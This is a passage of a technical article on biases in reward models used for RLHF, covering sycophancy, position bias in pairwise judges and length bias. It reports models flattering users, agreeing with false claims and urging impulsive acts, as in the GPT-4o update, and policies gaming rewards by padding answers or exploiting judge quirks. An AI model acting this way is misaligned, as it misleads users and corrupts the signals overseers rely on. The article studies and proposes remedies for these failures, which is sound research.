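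All three reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was similar across the models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. A policy can still become more sycophantic on those prompts.

The team then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model, this time without any instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on those with a negative gap. The same language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

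The best-of-N result is partly to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It does show that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to ordinary ones. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain, because an answer written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the team did not control for tone or length. The reward models were also small. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on five newer models.

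### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind that reached the public. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

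The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because this feedback can favour agreeable answers.

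A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 lower for agreeing with a false claim than for correcting it, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward is 0.14 lower for agreeing, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 higher, so agreement starts to grow, although neither reward has changed. Thumbs data also come from the people who wrote the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophantic rewards.

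OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, which couldn't show whether the model had learned to please them too much.

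OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company did, since it had little reason to invent admissions that it added the thumbs reward, lacked a sycophancy test and overruled its testers. The account is much weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and published no rates of sycophancy before and after the update. It also didn't report a training run without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that one change contributed and which outsiders can't run themselves.

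In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it would change its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process. It reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested a similar effect by placing a short profile of the user directly before the question. All 14 models they tried, including GPT-5.2, then agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

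### AI judges instead of raters

Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback that doesn't come from people. But AI judges can also reward agreement, depending on their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write judging guidelines for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guideline for social harmony was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

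The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against each guideline and against a version that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the policies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under the original guidelines and 36.9% under the opposites. The original guidelines produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily during training. But the team had picked values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant guideline can reward agreement, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

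Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found the same problem in a reward derived from a document that discourages sycophancy. They turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models scored answers on each criterion, then ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. For each model, the team fitted the weighted sum of scores that best reproduced its rankings. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS 20B and near zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B, which means that Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy despite the constitution. This would not have been visible in the single score of an ordinary reward model, but here it is a separate weight that a developer can change.

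### Taking the payment for agreement out

The direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever an answer is sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a linear probe, a single-layer classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and returns a sycophancy score $S$. The corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, S(x,y).$$

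They set λ so that, among 32 answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied on average three-quarters as much as the original reward, so the original reward still carried more weight.

Their first training set for the probe contained opinion questions, and every answer that agreed with the user was labelled sycophantic. A probe trained only on these would penalise any agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. They therefore added film reviews whose tone the user described correctly or incorrectly, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when it repeated the user's mistake. Two further sets of open-ended questions brought the training data to about 400 examples, and the probe classified 94% of test examples correctly.

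The corrected reward was tested on requests for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Sycophancy was measured as the difference between how often each claim made the feedback more positive than it was without any opinion. In best-of-N sampling with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, this difference grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the corrected one. Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on AI preferences, already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

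The test does not show whether the answers stayed useful. One of the probe's training sets used neutral comments on poems as its non-sycophantic examples, so the probe may have learned to penalise strong opinions, whether positive or negative. Blander feedback would also shrink the difference. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on performance to future work, and they didn't train a policy on the corrected reward.

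Shapira and colleagues approach the penalty from theory. They ask which policy stays closest to the ordinary RLHF solution, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with false claims no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one. Training reaches it by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer that agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

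In the first example, the penalty is 0.5 × ln(11.0/4.1), or about 0.5. Agreeing answers then score 0.7, the same as corrections, and the rate of agreement falls from 54% back to 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two agreeing answers or of two corrections, so whatever else the reward model has learned about quality still affects the odds within each group.

This penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but leaves the original 30% in place. Because it requires many scored answers to every prompt, the authors suggest using a single λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement from rising but may let it rise on individual prompts. They cite the probe experiment as empirical support for the single penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman chose λ by a different rule and penalised a graded score. Neither team trained a policy with the minimal penalty, so its advantage over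 a cruder one remains unmeasured.

Gaebler and colleagues varied the weight on sycophancy in their reward, which is a weighted sum. For each weight, they used the reward to pick the best answer from a fixed set of candidates and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. They then asked the model to rate the same text out of five twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy brought the two ratings much closer together for all three models. It also did so for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

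They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights, apart from two criteria about political arguments. Sycophancy therefore can't have a positive weight, even if the rankings favour it. The results were qualitatively similar. The constraint doesn't guarantee a penalty for sycophancy, because the weight can be zero. If the judges like warm answers and warm answers tend to agree with the user, a positive weight on warmth can still reward agreement indirectly.

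### The need for a reliable detector

All of these corrections depend on recognising sycophancy, so the detector's mistakes become part of the reward. For example, a detector that mistakes a true claim for a false one penalises the policy for correctly agreeing with it. If the starting policy agrees with the claim 70% of the time and the original reward scores agreement and disagreement equally, a penalty of 0.5 at β = 0.5 cuts agreement to 46%.

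The detector can also make the opposite mistake and miss agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the false claim only by implication. This can undo the penalty's effect. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers from the policy that starts at 30% agreement, the penalty lowers the other nine to the level of answers that correct the claim, but the missed answers keep their lead of 0.5. Agreement then rises only to 33% at β = 0.5, but it rises to 87% at β = 0.1, nearly all of it from answers that the detector misses.

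An error rate near 10% is realistic. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for this purpose was also given notes on whether each claim was valid, and it disagreed with the majority of human labellers on 8% of examples. Errors at that rate do little harm to an average over thousands of answers. They matter more in a reward, because training reinforces answers that the detector wrongly scores too highly.

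Gaebler and colleagues reduced one source of error by testing for sycophancy directly. Their first criterion relied on signs such as praise, which good writing may deserve. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model and checks whether the model's judgement has changed. If the model praises a poem with or without the user's opinion, the praise is not sycophantic. This test requires generating at least one extra answer for every answer graded, whereas a probe uses activations that the reward model has already computed.

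Some difference between the two ratings remained even under the strongest penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to imprecise grading, since a sycophantic answer can still win if its sycophancy score is too low. They suggest averaging several gradings. They selected answers from fixed sets of candidates, so the policy could not find new wording that the grader would miss, unlike in the rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

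## Answer order in models that compare two answers

Position bias is easier to detect than sycophancy. A program can swap the two answers and compare the verdicts, whereas correcting sycophancy requires determining whether the user is right. Position bias is also safer to remove, because a judge loses no useful information by ignoring an answer's position.

### Why a slot can affect the verdict

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping two answers can't change which one it prefers. A pairwise judge model reads the second answer with the first already in its context, and it may be more likely to write one verdict label, such as "A" or "B", than the other. Its verdict can therefore change when the answers are swapped. Training data can also teach it to favor one position. If the chosen answer comes first in 60% of training pairs, adding ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to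 the log-odds of choosing the first answer lowers the loss.

In the simplest description of the bias, the log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

$$d + b \ \text{ if A comes first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ if A comes second},$$

where $d$ is A's lead in quality and $b$ is the value of the first slot. Suppose A is better by 0.4 and the first slot is worth 0.8. With A first, the log-odds are 1.2, and the judge picks A 77% of the time. With B first, they are −0.4, and the judge picks B 60% of the time. Whichever answer comes first is the likely winner. Averaging the two log-odds gives (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4, which is A's true lead, but the judge has to run twice.

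Whenever $b$ is larger than the gap in quality, the likely winner depends on the order of the answers. Pan and colleagues likewise report in their survey that position bias is greatest when the answers are close in quality. During training, a judge compares answers that one policy writes to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality.

A program that records only the winner in each order would get one vote for A and one for B, so it would report a tie and lose A's lead of 0.4. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't help either, because majority voting reduces the randomness in the verdict and so makes the answer's position matter more. With a majority vote over nine verdicts, A wins about 96% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second.

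Averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers the true lead only if the favored position adds the same amount to either answer. If A's true lead is 0.4, and the position adds 0.8 to A but only 0.4 to B, the average is 0.6.

### How often order decides

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) tested five judges on six sets of answer pairs, in the original order and with every pair swapped. RRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, changed the most. On PPE-IFEval, a test of which answer follows the instructions, its accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. If the better answer was always in the same slot before the swap, RRM-7B picked one slot about 73% of the time across the two orders.

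With the answer order shuffled separately for each pair, RRM-7B scored 51.0%, about what guessing would produce, even though its verdicts followed a strong pattern. Shuffling can therefore hide position bias in the overall score.

The effect of answer order varied widely between tests and judges. RRM-7B's accuracy changed by 44 points on another instruction-following test but by 8 to 12 on the remaining four. For two versions of another reasoning judge, RM-R1-7B, accuracy changed by an average of 4.6 and 6.2 points. Small differences are unreliable here, because shuffled accuracy should fall between the accuracies for the two fixed orders, but on one test RRM-7B scored 65.5% with shuffling and 53.8% and 64.7% in the fixed orders.

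Results like these could be hard to interpret when two answers are similar in quality, because a judge might reasonably prefer either. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Each of its 250 pairs contains a correct proof and a flawed one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of five judges got right with the correct proof first, with it second, and in both orders. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages by subtraction, assuming that every verdict named one of the two proofs.

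| Judge | Correct first | Correct second | Right in both orders | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 30.0 | 18.9 |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0 | 60.4 | 44.4 | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2 | 58.4 | 32.0 | 1.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 85.5 | 0.4 |

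DeepSeek-Prover, a model trained to write proofs, almost always picked the first answer. Most of the judges in the study also favoured the first, but Selene and RISE-Judge, two models trained specifically for judging, favoured the second. A developer therefore can't correct an unfamiliar judge's bias by assuming it favours the first answer.

Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, changed its choice of proof on 35% of pairs when the order changed. Not all of these changes are due to position bias. On about 10% of pairs, it picked the proof in the second slot both times, which a preference for the first slot can't explain. The team sampled verdicts with some randomness, so a verdict could change even if the order stayed the same. The difference between the last two columns, about 15 points for Opus, is a better estimate of its net preference for the first slot.

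That difference equals the gap between the first two accuracy columns. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses such a gap (accuracy in the original order minus accuracy in the reversed order) as its main measure of position bias in models that judge images. The measure works only if the better item tends to occupy the same slot in the original data. If the better item comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first item scores 50% in both orders, and the gap is zero. *AesRM* (2026) instead counts how often the same slot wins in both orders. This would detect that judge's bias, but the count also includes random changes in preference. By this measure, UniRM, which judges videos, changed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

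Ulusan and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Under this strict rule, random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. The rule also makes direct comparison look worse than scoring each proof separately, which gave Opus 70.1%. But averaged over the two orders, Opus was right in 77% of its direct comparisons. So position bias doesn't show that developers should stop comparing answers directly, provided they can run each comparison in both orders.

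### Lists of options in scalar models

A scalar model can still favour an option because of its position in a list. Fein and colleagues tested five scalar models by putting four options in the user's message and moving the correct one through positions A to D. For each position, they measured how often the answer naming the correct option scored highest. An unbiased model would be equally accurate in every position.

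All five models had a significant bias. Fein and colleagues reported deviations of 2 to 28%. In their detailed results, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points. The highest value came from an older DeBERTa-based model on school mathematics questions. A standard deviation of 27.7 across four positions means that accuracy in the best and worst positions differed by at least 48 points, so the standard deviation understates how much a single change of position can affect accuracy.

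Fein and colleagues also listed the options in an ordinary sentence ("The answer is either…") and compared accuracy with the correct option first and last. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the four newer models favoured the first. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they tested it, had an accuracy gap of 24.3 points on the mathematics questions, 1.8 points on the broad knowledge test MMLU, and none on a third set. The mathematics answers gave only the result, without working, so the model may have had little besides position to go on. The team reduced the bias in some of the models by editing their internal activations.

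People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, but they do ask which of three laptops to buy or which of two treatments is safer. A reward model biased toward the first option would give a higher score to an answer that recommends it. A policy can learn to exploit this bias by recommending whatever the user mentions first, whereas it can't exploit the order in which a program shows answers to a judge. Fein and colleagues raised the general concern but did not train a policy to test it.

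*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges score answers against a rubric, changing the order of items in their instructions can also change which candidate ranks first. With GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias on average, the top candidate changed in 21 to 38% of cases. The average bias can be small even when many winners change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

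### Training a judge to ignore order

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the answers during training, so that an answer's position doesn't indicate whether it is better. Xu and colleagues did this when training Rubric-ARM, a judge that first writes a rubric for the prompt and then compares the answers against it. They used GRPO and mainly rewarded correct verdicts. Swapping the answers changed the trained judge's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B.

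Xu and colleagues credit the shuffling for much of this stability but did not report results for a version trained without it. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also uses rubrics but was trained only to imitate examples, already changed by just 2.5 points. The rubrics, the underlying model or the earlier training may therefore explain most of the difference from RRM-7B.

With shuffled answers, a judge also gains little reward from losing its bias. In the example where the better answer leads by 0.4 and the slot is worth 0.8, the biased judge picks the better answer 77% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, an average of 58.5%. Without the bias it would be right 59.9% of the time, so its average reward would rise by less than 1.5 percentage points.

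Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders penalizes position bias more strongly. If the two verdicts are independent, the biased judge earns this reward 31% of the time and the unbiased one 36%. J1, a training method that Whitehouse and colleagues introduced in 2025, similarly rewards a judge for consistent verdicts across the two orders, according to Pan and colleagues.

Consistency between orders is only useful if the verdicts are also correct, because a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models tested in FormalRewardBench, had 98.4% agreement between orders and 0% accuracy. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that it consistently chose the wrong proof. But the model would have to recognise correct proofs to avoid them so reliably, so it seems more likely that the scoring program couldn't use its verdicts.

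*ConsistRM* (2026) applies consistency to self-training, in which a judge learns from labels it generates itself, so the method needs no new human labels. It reports gains of up to a modest 5.3 points on a score that counts a verdict only if it is the same in both answer orders.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these ideas in a model that judges creative writing. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet critique and score the answers in 1,000 preference pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. The team kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions of each pair.

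These examples were perfectly balanced, yet the fine-tuned judge favoured the second answer. Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs then brought the share of verdicts for the first answer to about 50%. That share still varied from batch to batch, so Jia and colleagues added a weight to the training signal for correct verdicts:

$$w_{\text{first}} = \frac{n_{\text{second}}}{n/2}, \qquad w_{\text{second}} = \frac{n_{\text{first}}}{n/2}.$$

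Here $n$ is the batch size, and $n_{\text{first}}$ and $n_{\text{second}}$ are the numbers of verdicts for the first and second answers. If the judge picks the first answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for the first answer counts 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for the second counts 1.2 times as much. Training therefore reinforces correct verdicts more strongly for the slot the judge picks less often.

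The weight visibly reduced the variation between batches. But a steady 50% does not guarantee consistent verdicts, because a judge could favour the first slot on half the prompts and the second on the other half. Jia and colleagues did not report how often the trained judge's verdicts changed when they swapped the answers in a pair.

### From the judge to the policy

The clearest test of whether order bias affects a trained policy comes from image generation. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, which makes 28 pairs, and each image's reward depended on how many comparisons it won. The team varied only how they queried the judge.

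In the one-order version, the judge saw each pair once, with the earlier-generated image first. The image shown first won 62.5% of these comparisons, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's place in the group is unrelated to its quality. In the other two versions, the judge saw each pair in both orders. One counted a vote from each order, and the other, which Chang and colleagues call Swap-Pair, added the log-odds.

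The team also used each method to pick the best of eight images without training the generator. For this test, the table shows how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each method achieved. For training, it shows the share of prompts on which the trained generator beat the original. Both measures come from HPSv2.1, a separate model that predicts human preferences.

| Method | Judge calls per prompt | Best-of-8 | Trained, 200 steps | Trained, 600 steps |
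|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 47.7% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Both orders, votes | 56 | 56.1% | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Both orders, log-odds | 56 | 64.2% | 66.4% | 74.3% |

Asking in both orders helped selection much more than it helped training. With votes, the second order added 8.4 points in best-of-8 but only 0.6 after 200 training steps. This is probably because a wrong choice in best-of-8 is final, while errors in training partly cancel over many prompts. A generator can't learn to have its images placed first, so the undeserved reward adds noise without pushing training in a consistent direction. Length bias is different because a policy can learn to write longer answers.

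Most of the gain in training came from replacing votes with log-odds. When the two orders disagree, votes produce a tie, which happened on 45% of pairs of highly ranked images in a separate test. Log-odds still show which image the judge preferred overall. In best-of-8, Swap-Pair also uses a rule for resolving cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so its lead there doesn't come only from log-odds.

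After 200 steps, Swap-Pair led the one-order version by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 6.4 over 24 repeated runs. Human raters preferred its images in 54.6% of comparisons, with an interval of 50.8 to 58.3. The lead is probably real but small. Order bias clearly distorted the rewards, but the experiment doesn't establish how much the bias harmed the generator, and Chang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it caused the gap.

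The 56 judge calls added about 39 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 42. The extra time was worthwhile, because the version that used only one answer order still performed worse when given the same total computing time.

The arithmetic applies equally to text, but the most effective method is harder to use with many text judges. Qwen3-VL-8B gave its verdict immediately, so the team could read off the probability of each label. Many text judges write out their reasoning first, and that reasoning has often determined the verdict before they state it. A developer would have to sample several verdicts in each order to estimate the log-odds, or use votes and accept that some will tie. Chang and colleagues leave judges of this kind to future work.

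Position bias can also weaken training when each answer has a fixed slot. Some text pipelines compare every new answer with one reference answer. If the new answer always comes first and the judge strongly favours that slot, nearly every new answer wins. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group of answers, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal.

Xu and colleagues guard against order bias by comparing each new answer with the reference in both orders. The new answer earns 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for winning neither. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and chat, compared with 52.3 when trained with RM-R1 as the judge. The two runs used different judges, so the gain can't be attributed to comparing the answers in both orders. Neither Xu and colleagues nor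 Jia and colleagues report training a text policy with and without the order correction using the same judge.

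## Separate outputs for quality and length

Length, unlike answer order, gives some information about quality, so a reward model that ignored it would judge quality less accurately. Several teams have therefore trained reward models with separate outputs for quality and length, then trained the policy on the quality output alone. This weakens the link between reward and length. It is harder to establish that the remaining output measures quality, because preference data don't record how much length influenced each choice.

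### Two heads on one network

The best-known version is *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary reward model has one head, the final layer that produces the score. ODIN has two, which return a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_c)+r^L(x,y_c)-r^Q(x,y_r)-r^L(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss doesn't determine which head does what. Both heads are linear functions of the same internal state, so moving part of the score from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged. Two more terms divide the work:

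$$\mathcal{L}^L(y) = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell), \qquad \mathcal{L}^O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between a head's scores and answer length $\ell$ over a training batch. The first term is lowest when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a correlation of 1. $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the two heads' weights, and the second term is zero when they are perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also have no correlation with length, so the team normalised the weights to rule this out. The full loss is

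$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^R + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(y_c) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(y_r) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^O,$$

with $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ both set to 1. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses $r^Q$ as the reward.

Chen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model to train ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

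They then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the starting policy. Since GPT-4 may favour longer answers, they compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's policies scored highest, even though the team had given the standard reward model a length penalty, a cap on rewards and a larger search over settings. Eight students also compared answers at matched lengths, on 60 prompts for each pair of policies, and preferred ODIN's in every pairing. In one example, a user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. ODIN's policy replied in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A policy trained with the standard reward and a length penalty made the same correction in 69 tokens, many of them offering further help.

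The near-zero correlation makes ODIN look more neutral than it is. The loss, as written, measures correlation among the chosen answers in a batch and, separately, among the rejected ones. Each group pools answers to different prompts, so the correlation can be zero even if the reward model scores the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

Some of that preference remained in Chen and colleagues' own test set, where raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The quality head agreed with the raters on 82.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. It therefore preferred the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, less often than the standard reward model (78%) but more often than the raters (66%).

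### A small model that absorbs the easy pattern

Four months before ODIN, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used two separate networks and no measure of length. The main reward model had 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues trained a "bias-only" model alongside it, with 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input. The noise obscures an answer's meaning but leaves its number of tokens unchanged. They expected this model to pick up length, based on earlier evidence that small models with high learning rates pick up simple patterns.

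The method is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result, which amounts to adding their score leads. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes the main model with a force of

$$1 - \sigma(d_{\text{main}} + d_{\text{bias}}),$$

where each $d$ is the lead that a model gives the chosen answer. Suppose the main model is undecided and the small model gives the longer answer a lead of 2. If raters chose the longer answer, the force is 0.12, so the main model learns little from a pair that length already explains. If they chose the shorter one, the force is 0.88. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that length gets wrong. Before PPO, the team discards the small model.

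In a test with a policy based on Alpaca, an early open model, PPO lengthened answers by 34% with the standard reward model and by 14% with the product of experts. Human raters preferred the policy trained with the product of experts to the standard one in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The reward model's own correlation between reward and length fell modestly across three base models, from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22, and from 0.18 to 0.15.

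The loss has no term for length, so the small bias-only model can learn any pattern that is easy to learn. When Shen and colleagues varied model size, the bias-only model was at most one percentage point less accurate than the main one. At 560 million parameters it got 56.4% of pairs right, which length alone could explain. At 7.1 billion it got 66.7%, so it had evidently learned something about content too. The design works only if the bias-only model is too weak to understand the answers, and developers have no direct way to check how weak it needs to be. ODIN avoids this problem by training one head specifically to track length.

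### Errors when raters chose the longer answer

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN on the WebGPT dataset, where Singhal and colleagues had found that nearly all of the reward gain came with extra length. They also tested balancing the training pairs by length. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, its correlation with length, and its error rate in two groups of test pairs.

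| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, raters chose longer | Errors, raters chose shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both established remedies removed the correlation, but they lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues conclude that the remedies overcorrect because they suppress length on every question, including those that call for a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite the result as evidence that length provides information about quality.

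The doubling is weaker evidence of overcorrection than it seems. Bu and colleagues labeled a prompt "length-sensitive" whenever the chosen answer was the longer one, but raters may have chosen it because it was correct. A bias toward longer answers also lowers the standard model's error rate of 19.5%, because a model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors in this group. The gap between each model's error rates on the two groups is a better sign of overcorrection. The standard model's error rate was 45 points higher when raters chose the shorter answer, while ODIN's was 6 points higher when they chose the longer one. ODIN did overcorrect on this dataset, but only slightly, and most of its new errors came from no longer favoring longer answers.

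ODIN's 4.3-point loss of overall accuracy on WebGPT is more serious, but it is also hard to interpret, because the test labels come from the same kind of rater as the training labels. If raters sometimes chose a padded answer by mistake, a reward model without the length bias should disagree with them more often. WebGPT may also be an unusually hard case, since the standard reward model there had learned little besides length. On OpenAssistant, ODIN lost less than a point of accuracy.

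### A length weight for each prompt

The adaptive model in the table keeps the length score and decides how much to use. A third head reads only the prompt and returns a weight $w(x)$, so the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y).$$

If the length head gives an answer a lead of 0.5, a weight of 1 keeps the full lead and a weight of 0.1 reduces it to 0.05. Bu and colleagues train the quality and length heads with ODIN's two extra terms, and train each head to predict the raters' choices by itself. They train the weight through the ranking loss on the combined reward, without separate labels, so it rises for the kinds of prompt where rewarding length helps predict the raters' choices.

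The team tested whether the weight adapts using questions from four online advice forums. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and used the change in accuracy to measure how much each reward model relied on length. The adaptive model's reliance on length followed human ratings across the forums more closely than that of ODIN or the standard model, but four forums are too few to conclude much about prompts in general.

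The adaptive model also produced the best policy after PPO. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the standard policy's on 37% of prompts and the standard policy's on 28%, with ties on the rest. Against the same standard policy, ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the policy trained on balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. Answers averaged 261 tokens for the standard policy, 228 for the adaptive one, 206 for ODIN's and 125 for the one trained on balanced data. A bias toward longer answers in GPT-4o could explain why the adaptive policy did better than ODIN's, but not why it beat the standard policy, whose answers were longer.

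The gain in accuracy was less consistent. In four further tests, on two other datasets and with two other base models, the adaptive model was always more accurate than ODIN and balancing, but it was more accurate than the standard reward model in only one test.

A weight on length that is learned from raters' choices also reflects their mistakes. If raters are easily impressed by long answers to legal questions, the model will learn a high weight for those questions, and a policy can raise its reward on them by padding. The method limits which prompts reward padding, but it cannot distinguish prompts that need a long answer from those where long answers merely impress people.

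### Fitting the curve before removing it

ODIN and the plain length penalty both treat the relationship between length and reward as linear. If it isn't, a linear correction can create new errors. Suppose the length bonus rises by 0.02 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops, and a developer subtracts 0.01 per token. An answer of 50 tokens keeps a bonus of 0.5, one of 100 tokens keeps 1.0, and one of 300 tokens gets a penalty of 1.0. The corrected reward favours answers of about 100 tokens, whatever the question.

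*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, learns the shape first. The method, called FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. The team trains a standard reward model, leaving its length bias in place.
2. A tiny network of about 6,400 parameters, which sees only an answer's length, learns to produce an output $\hat r(\ell)$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
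3. The reward model trains further on the Bradley–Terry loss plus $|\rho(r,\hat r)|$, which penalises any remaining correlation with the fitted curve. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the curve follows the reward model as it changes.

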